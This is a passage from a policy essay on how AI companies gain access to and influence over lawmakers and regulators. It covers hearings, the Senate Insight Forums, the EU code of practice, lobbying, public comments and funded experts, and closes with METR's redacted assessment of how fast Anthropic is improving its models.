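Committees invite relatively more federal officials and researchers to hearings without a bill. Ban and colleagues argue that a chair with no bill to defend is free to learn, whereas a chair with a bill wants to know who will support it and who will fight it. Corporations also get a larger share of the seats at these exploratory hearings, while unions and membership groups become more prominent once there is a bill. Most congressional work on AI so far has been exploratory. The data do not show whether early witnesses shape the bills that follow, but they are in a better position to do so.

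Party politics also affects who is invited. When the president's party does not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share from universities and think tanks rises by about two points. The fall in officials is concentrated on subjects the president cares about. A committee can therefore hear less from federal officials, its best independent check on the labs, for partisan reasons.

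Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment advised it on new technology until the House's Republican majority cut off the office's funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that in the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the proportion of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees, and stayed down. The office's staff had helped committees find scientists and judge between them. Two committees are a small sample, and Congress was cutting committee staff at the same time. Still, the result suggests that legislatures need some expertise of their own to find experts, and that those without any will depend more on the people who come to them.

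Proof that testimony influenced legislation is rarer than records of who testified. In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal told witnesses that he could go through his draft framework for AI legislation and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Ban, Park and You quote this in *Hearings on the Hill* as an example of testimony feeding into legislation. His remark is better evidence than an attendance list because he linked the proposals to the testimony himself. But he was thanking the witnesses, so he may have overstated their influence, and legislators can also cite testimony that supports what they already planned to propose.

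### Contacts before there is a rule to discuss

Hearings are public, but much advice reaches government before anything is made public. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. The law told the agency to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, so it had to find out what those plants could do. A regulator that wanted to hold every AI developer to the best current safety practice would likewise have to find out what that practice is.

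Wagner and colleagues used the agency's logs to count its contacts with outside groups before it published each proposal. The agency averaged nearly 180 contacts per rule, about 170 of them with industry. Of the industry contacts, 84 were informal, such as meetings, calls and letters, and 86 were written exchanges that began with the agency's requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7, so they had no contact with the agency on at least a quarter of the rules.

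Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting the usual forms of capture. They attribute the imbalance to the rulemaking process. Companies learn that a rule is coming because the agency writes to them for data, while public-interest groups get no such letter and may not know that work has started. One EPA official defended this early contact to the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, saying the alternative was to write rules from textbooks when "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

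This is about as strong as evidence of industry's presence gets, and the true number of contacts was probably higher, because the agency had no duty to log them. The evidence of influence is weaker. Wagner and colleagues compared proposed rules with final ones and found that rules on which industry commented more also had more changes that weakened them. They had no drafts from before the proposals, so they could not measure what those 170 contacts had changed. Some of the contacts must have made the rules more accurate.

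An example from Coglianese comes closer to showing influence. A rule about wood preserving drew comments from 267 people and organisations, but only three groups litigated it. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won several points during the rulemaking but stayed out of the litigation, and the litigation undercut those gains. The rule's content changed after one side had stopped taking part, which is hard to explain unless the remaining participants influenced it.

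Nobody outside government can make a similar count for the unpublished framework under which American officials reviewed AI models in 2026.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings on AI, called Insight Forums. The guest list drew complaints before the first meeting opened. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it let the technology companies lobby "without anybody to push back against them" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer because the film studios and the screenwriters' union were invited and no such artists were. Schumer replied that the group was balanced, according to Axios (2023).

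The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later published a full list of who attended their forums. It has 31 names for the first forum. Eight worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft, most of them as chief executives or presidents. The others included the heads of three unions, several civil-rights leaders and Deborah Raji, an academic researcher who audits AI systems. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, was wrong to write that only powerful tech executives attended. Over all nine forums the list has 174 entries, with a few people appearing twice, and 16 of them, or 9 per cent, are for those five companies. Half of those 16 are from the first forum.

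The forums were in some ways broader than ordinary hearings. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counts 13 union representatives among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums. That is 10 per cent, whereas unions supply about 2 per cent of witnesses at congressional hearings. The forum on innovation had nobody from the five big companies, but it did have Cohere, a smaller developer, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open-weight models. However, the tracker lists nobody as a serving federal official, while in Ban and colleagues' data officials are the largest group of witnesses and among the most analytical. The senators had held a classified briefing on AI that summer, but no government expert was at the forums to respond to the companies in front of them.

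Counting only the five companies also understates the industry's share, since the list includes many investors, chip makers and defence contractors. The last forum, on national security, had 21 guests. Miller found that two civil-liberties groups and one union were the only counterweights to the technology and defence companies. Schumer referred to China or the Chinese government eight times in his short opening remarks, and he put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Guests hardly discussed whether the government should spend more on military AI. According to the senators' summary, participants "agreed" on the need for robust investment, but a different group of guests might have disagreed.

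At the forum on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked each of the 17 guests for a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that several people answered zero and that this "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest". If he was right, the average estimate depended on who was invited. But Russell had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and there is no public transcript to check his account against. The guests' beliefs may also have come before their financial interest, since people who see no danger in AI are more willing to invest in it.

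Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and spoke at the seventh forum, defended holding the forums in private. He told Lazzaro that nobody was playing to the cameras, that the senators' questions were well informed and that about 80 congressional staff were taking notes. His account suggests that people learned something from the forums, but it doesn't show what they learned or whether it was true.

The best place to look for influence is the policy roadmap that the four senators published in May 2024. Its most prominent number is a call for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI. According to the senators, everyone at the forum on innovation supported spending at that level. But the figure came from before the forums, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Schmidt had chaired. Schmidt and the commission's former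 executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, both attended the first forum, and Bajraktari also attended the one on innovation. So a recommendation they had helped to write came back to the Senate as a consensus of outside experts. However, the guests who agreed to it also included an official of the AFL-CIO union federation and the president of the civil-rights organisation NAACP, who had no obvious reason to favour the labs.

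Reactions to the roadmap are weak evidence for the same conclusion. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that IBM's chief executive, who had attended the first forum, praised it. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president had spoken at the forum on privacy, thanked the senators for their effort but objected that the roadmap played down or left out key public-interest values. By the group's own account, its president had not had much influence.

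### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The clearest difference in access between labs and everyone else arose in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code explains how companies that provide general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025).

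*Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, describes how the feedback worked. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The reported list of invitations included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, universities, smaller companies and publishers, attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They had to submit questions beforehand through an app, participants voted on them, and officials normally took the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil-society groups got one workshop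 of their own, after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was fair in terms of headcount. It was also reasonable to give providers extra time, because they know how their models work and the code would bind them, not its writers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Much of the campaigners' account rests on anonymous insiders, and the Commission had not answered the campaigners' questions by the time they published. But *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), co-written by a retired Commission director, similarly alleges that in the final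 weeks a few leading American companies had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text.

The case for influence is stronger here than in the Senate because there are successive drafts to compare. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to the optional ones. The third draft did so. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of data sets bought from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

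According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained their treatment of fundamental rights by arguing that a model's developer cannot know every use that others will make of it, so the businesses that build products on it should answer for those uses. That argument may have persuaded them on its merits, whoever made it first. The final code partly reversed the change. It did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, but it requires developers to list further risks that their models could pose. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that providers had won "important concessions" and that lawmakers had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

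If the companies did change the text, they may have done so through bargaining power rather than by changing what anyone believed. The code was voluntary, and the Commission needed signatures. Meta had said that it would not sign, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil-society representative told the campaigners. The US government was also pressing the Commission to loosen the code. Officials who knew how dangerous the models were might have made the same concessions. In that case, the private workshops would have mattered more because they let the labs find out how much the drafters would give up than because of what the labs taught the drafters.

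The imbalance extends beyond the code to the committee that writes the EU's technical standards for AI, where civil society holds 9 per cent of the seats, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

### Lobbying budgets and ministers' diaries

Lobbying by AI companies in the United States reached new highs in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 22 per cent more than in the second and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and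 OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, both from a low base. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. These first-half figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives a considerably lower total for that quarter, with $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together and less for Nvidia than for Anthropic alone. The totals probably differ because some counts include payments to outside lobbying firms and others don't.

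The sums alone don't show which companies were present or had influence, because disclosure forms do not list whom a lobbyist met. Meta and Google also lobby on many issues besides AI. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The spending may also be a response to proposed laws, since Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it and companies spend more when they have more to fear. The figures do show which companies can afford to lobby Congress every week.

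Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on lobbying in the EU about technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of corporate power.

The British figures come closer to measuring who actually meets officials, because the government publishes ministers' meetings. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that ministers held 90 meetings with executives from the same five companies between July and December 2024. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had 15 meetings with Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, or with people representing them, between January and March 2025. Meeting technology companies is part of a technology secretary's job, so the useful comparison is with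 his meetings with everyone else, which these counts leave out. Baroness Jones, a minister in the same government, called the claim that it listened only to big technology companies "as unfair as it is unfounded".

In October 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, met Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI developers, but she also met Universal Music Group about AI and copyright. Her department's list of ministers' meetings (DSIT, 2026) gives the minister, the date, the organisation and a few words on the purpose. The entry for CoreWeave is "To discuss AI infrastructure", which doesn't show what the company claimed or whether she believed it.

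Some contact does not appear in the public record. The Guardian revealed that Varun Chandra, a business adviser to the prime minister, held 16 undisclosed meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. The subjects included AI and regulation, and in one meeting he offered to help an executive see the prime minister. British political advisers do not have to publish their meetings as ministers do, and confirming these meetings took 12 months of freedom-of-information requests, according to Eastern Eye.

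## Written evidence and sources that only look independent

Outsiders don't know what Google told the prime minister's adviser, but they can usually read what a company wrote to an American agency that asked for comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency must consider the comments, and it publishes the final rule with its reasons and an explanation of how it dealt with them. Opponents can use the comments on file to challenge the rule in court. Agencies also publish requests for information, which ask for views without proposing a rule, and several of the main American consultations on AI have taken this form.

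Individuals and large companies can use the same web form, and the agency must consider every submission. Wagner (2010) argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that this openness, which might seem to remedy private access, had given well-funded parties a new way to dominate an agency. Reformers in the 1970s won open records, open meetings and easier access to the courts, but no limit on how much anyone could submit. Because the agency must consider everything, participants have good reason to send too much. Wagner calls the missing limit "filter failure" and its result "information capture". Other writers also use the second term for withholding or selecting information, but Wagner means flooding the agency with it.

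Suppose an agency proposes a rule on testing frontier models. A lab sends 200 pages on test methods, meets the agency's staff, follows each meeting with a memo, and asks for more changes after the final rule comes out. A nurses' union that worries about AI in hospitals has one policy officer, who would need weeks to read the lab's filings. She files four pages and goes back to her other work. By the time the agency settles the details, only its own staff and the lab are still following the argument, and no one else is left to point out which of the 200 pages matter.

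The lab in this example may only have wanted to be thorough. Wagner stresses that information capture needs no bad intent and can happen even to officials determined to resist industry. A company can prevail by outlasting its opponents without convincing them. Her evidence came from pollution rules, but she expected the problem wherever the issues are technical and the people a rule protects are numerous and scattered, which is also true of frontier AI.

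### What commenters cite on AI

If companies flood agencies with technical material about AI, the comments they submit should contain it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for such material in 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect documents on one proposal or request. All the dockets were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. After exclusions, 2,664 comments remained.

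They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract every hyperlink, footnote and reference that a commenter gave as evidence, and checked it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the hand-marked citations, depending on the type, and about a fifth of what it extracted did not match them. They then sorted the citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared commenters, holding comment length constant. The table shows their ratios converted into the number of citations in a comment of typical length.

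| Commenter | Citations | Relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The top four groups are too close to rank, but all four clearly cite more than businesses do. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, though the associations often speak for the same companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work between them.

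They conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is fair for businesses in general, but it is weak evidence about the labs, because the study groups incumbent labs with every other company that commented. Holding length constant also removes part of what Wagner worried about, since flooding an agency with information involves long documents. Citations point to material the agency could have found itself, whereas the labs' advantage comes from what they have not published. A lab also has less need to cite sources in a public comment if it has already briefed the agency privately.

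Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work, including its website. They found that 38 commenters, 5 per cent of those in this part of the study, made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, because studies of public-health consultations had found that food companies do, but self-citation turned out to depend on the particular organisation.

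The paper's discussion section claims more than its tables support. It states that businesses refer to their own research most often and suggests that this might be an attempt at information capture, but the tables show that 15.6 per cent of the research businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities. A university has thousands of researchers, so its self-citations can include a professor citing a colleague she has never met. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of the citations (75 of 117) went to preprints, which are posted without peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. AI researchers of every kind rely on preprints, which made up 42 per cent of all the research that commenters cited, so a preprint is not a sign of bad work. But an official who follows up a company's citations to its own research will usually find work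 that has not been peer reviewed.

According to the discussion section, government bodies also cite both laws and government documents at more than three times the rate of businesses. But the estimate for laws is 2.8 times, and there is too little data to rule out no difference.

The exclusions matter more than these slips. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80 per cent of these, and most of the others were form letters with a median length of 113 words. They also removed near-identical letters, such as a pair from an animation artist and the owner of a small animation studio, who both objected to AI companies' request for copyright exemptions. Excluding short letters is reasonable in a study of citations, since they rarely have any, but it means that the study describes written evidence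 only from people and organisations able to produce at least two pages. The model that compares types of evidence includes all 2,664 remaining comments but only 26 dockets, which suggests that the other 14 had no comments left.

Tran and colleagues did not measure influence, partly because many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule.

### Whose concerns reach the final document

They dropped the comments in which ordinary people described what AI was doing to them. Several other studies have compared what such people wrote with what governments then published.

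The largest American consultation on AI was for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The White House asked for views in February 2025, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared these responses with the finished plan using topic modelling, which groups words that tend to appear together into themes. Individuals wrote mainly about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

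This does not show that the companies persuaded anyone. Tech Brew (2025) reported that before the administration read the comments, it had already committed itself to American leadership in AI and to sparing businesses "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each presented their proposals as matters of national security, and OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. The companies may have been telling the government what it already believed. Comparing themes cannot tell this apart from persuasion, but in either case the artist's letter had little effect on the result.

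How researchers sort commenters can also hide who is speaking. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the same responses into "Big Tech", "Small Tech" and "Civil Society". They read 45 of them closely and found that the industry broadly wanted light regulation but was divided on much else, with Anthropic a notable exception in arguing for safety. Their civil society group includes individuals, universities and charities, but also JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association, whatever industry it represents. The paper states this, but an official who read only that "civil society" held some view would not know that the category included business lobbies.

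*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The American one, on open-weight models, drew 326 comments, 74 per cent of them from individuals and 9 per cent from firms. The Commerce Department had asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Alan Davidson, the official in charge, said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns", but did not say what they were. The agency's report noted that it had sought comments, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond and received 73 replies, more than half of them from academics. It published its final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft.

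Australia did better. Its consultation ran for two months, included roundtables and an online town hall, and received 510 submissions. Its interim response linked particular measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards, to what people had asked for. It also responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments changed its policy in response to the comments. That seems harsh on Australia given their own evidence, though a government can easily credit the public with a measure it had already chosen.

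### When donors and grantees comment together

Officials reading comments on a proposed rule look for agreement between parties with different interests. If a bank and a housing charity both call a mortgage rule too strict, the charity's comment seems to confirm the bank's. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested whether such agreement is independent. They matched the comments that large American companies and non-profits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016 with the tax returns of the companies' charitable foundations, which list every grant above $5,000.

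Most possible pairs of a company and a non-profit have nothing in common, so the chance that a given pair commented on the same rule in any one year was only 0.175 per cent. If the company had given the non-profit money in that year or the year before, the chance rose by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 per cent. This compares each pair with itself over time, so the rise does not merely reflect drug companies giving to health charities that care about the same rules. The strictest test also allows for years in which a company or a non-profit was unusually active. In that test the increase was 46 per cent, and gifts made in the year after a comment made no difference.

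The effect on the comments officials receive is larger than the low starting figure suggests. On the most economically important rules, for every five comments from the companies, agencies received three from non-profits with financial ties to a company commenting on the same rule. About half of those ties involved a recent gift.

The evidence that money changed what the non-profits wrote is weaker. After a gift, a non-profit's comment was closer in wording to the donor's, but only by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation. Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative each comment was, to check whether the two sides were using the same words to disagree. They found no sign that grantees opposed their donors, but the two comments did not become more similar in tone after a gift.

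When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 11 to 16 per cent of a standard deviation. At agencies that name commenters, the discussion was more than twice as likely to mention the company. Bertrand and colleagues did not compare comments with the rule itself, because legal text is too different from ordinary argument. The result therefore shows that the company got more attention, but not that it got the rule it wanted. Tran and colleagues note that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject.

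The harsher of two possible readings of this evidence is that non-profits sell their comments. Bertrand and colleagues give examples that are hard to explain otherwise. The Florida branch of the civil-rights organisation NAACP received $225,000 from a power company and filed comments supporting the company's position, copied word for word from its lobbying material. The state regulator cited the comments when it cut its energy-saving targets by 90 per cent. The Mobil oil company's foundation kept a budget document with a paragraph on "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants.

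On the milder reading, companies pay for the time of non-profits that already agree with them. This can still mislead an official about how opinion is divided. Suppose ten charities have honest views about a rule, five for and five against, but only one on each side can afford to write. If a company that dislikes the rule funds three more of its opponents, the official sees four charities against and one in favour, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything insincere. Bertrand and colleagues make the general point that officials who do not know about the gifts misread a non-profit's decision to comment.

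Hidden ties also reduce the benefit of consulting several sources. In the earlier example, averaging three independent sources gave an expected squared error of 33. If a common funder has led the sources to rely on the same facts, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expected squared error is 73. An official who does not know about the funder will think the average is more than twice as accurate as it is.

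The results come from an earlier period and other industries, but some bear on AI. The effects tended to be stronger for contentious rules and in industries dominated by a few firms, as frontier AI is. Non-profits that do research or policy work commented more than others, but a donation did less to prompt them to comment. The difference in effect was only marginally significant, but it is mildly reassuring about think tanks.

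### Who pays for outside experts on AI

Nobody seems to have matched gifts from AI labs with the comments of the organisations that received them. Doing so would be harder than it was for the older companies, because the method depends on the tax returns of corporate foundations, and Bertrand and colleagues could not trace gifts that companies made directly. Most of what is known about the labs' gifts comes from voluntary disclosure and journalism.

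In the clearest case, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards and for transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models. The gift was public, unlike the hidden grants in *Hall of Mirrors*, and the rules the group supports would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But the group does not publish its donors, so officials know about this gift because Anthropic chose to reveal it. An official who hears the same proposal from Anthropic and the group should not count them as two independent sources, even if the group would have held that view without the money.

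Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It described Open Philanthropy as tied to leading AI companies, and warned that the network's focus on AI catastrophe could draw attention away from other concerns and benefit those companies.

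The investigation is good evidence that the fellows were there, but it is less clear that they served the labs, since people who fear catastrophe from AI often want rules that labs would dislike. A philanthropist also has no product to protect, and without the fellows, congressional offices that cannot pay for technical staff may depend on the labs for advice. The more likely distortion is that one funder tends to choose people who share its view of which risks matter. A legislator who consults a fellow in her own office, another at an agency and a third at a think tank may then hear the same opinion three times and mistake it for a consensus.

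University research also depends on industry. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-military academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. Corporate safety research focuses more on the period before release, alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and testing, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. An official who consults the research literature on AI safety will therefore find more on the questions that labs study than on those they neglect, even if every paper is sound.

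Research funded by large technology companies also tends to be more prominent. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that papers funded by these companies were cited more, and were more insular, than papers with public funding or none. A search for the most influential work will therefore tend to turn up research that the industry paid for. This does not show that the papers are biased, since companies may fund the best researchers, but it makes citation counts a poor way to find independent experts.

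A researcher who takes no money from a company can still depend on its data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology research differs from most sciences that deal with a global problem because the industry facing regulation also produces and controls the data. For example, a publicly funded economist studying how office workers use a chatbot has to ask the company for its logs or find a way to do without them.

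## What labs let governments see and test

Nobody outside a lab can run its unreleased models without permission, so an official who wants a fact about one depends on the developer even more than an economist who needs chatbot logs does. Usually lab staff measure something, an outside evaluator or a government tester may check it, and the lab often decides how much of the result anyone else can read. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders could follow most of this process for one fact, the speed at which Anthropic was improving its models. That speed matters to governments because a lab whose AI helps to build its next AI may leave them less time to prepare for each new model.

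### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

The main outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR work on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

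METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and did not ask to. Anthropic had already measured them and gave METR the scores. These came from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR chose how to analyse the scores. It compared how quickly they rose before and after October 2025, dating each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it. In its main analysis, the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

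An official who followed only the public models could easily have missed this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that those models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

The 1.9 is more uncertain than METR's 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR could not tell whether this was because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers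 tune their models to benchmarks more.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

If the official had asked insiders how much AI was speeding things up, she might have heard a much larger number. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may also speed up less than individual work, because an engineer who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run.

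The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers faster, a lab has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the lab doubles the computing power, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 per cent. Tadepalli thinks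 this favours rules that limit computing power for research, so his disagreement with METR matters for policy. Unlike METR, he did not see Anthropic's internal figures. Some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations is not public, so it is hard for anyone else to say who is right.

### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The report came out in August and covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators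 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

| Where the estimate comes from | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private risk report | Just below 2, plausibly more |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 |
| METR, from all developers' benchmark scores | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement in October | About 2 |
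| Anthropic staff, on their own work only | 12 |

METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but only readers of the private version learned that Anthropic thought a figure above 2 was plausible. This is a small example of the selective but truthful disclosure that the economists' models describe. Anthropic doesn't appear to have been trying to hide the trend, because in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI that builds AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

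The wording still mattered, because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

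METR published that review 113 days after the end of the period the risk report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether a finding depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This makes Anthropic's silence easier to interpret than a lab's silence in Dye's model, where an official cannot tell whether the lab has bad results or no results. Here she knows that the evidence exists and that it affected the conclusion.

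She cannot weigh the evidence herself, though. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. One such bottleneck could be a shortage of computing power that left researchers with more ideas than they could test. METR's finding may matter more to a government making plans than the estimate of the current pace, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

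He takes METR to be implying that the redacted material contains a stronger case. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to make of it. A second team might therefore read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

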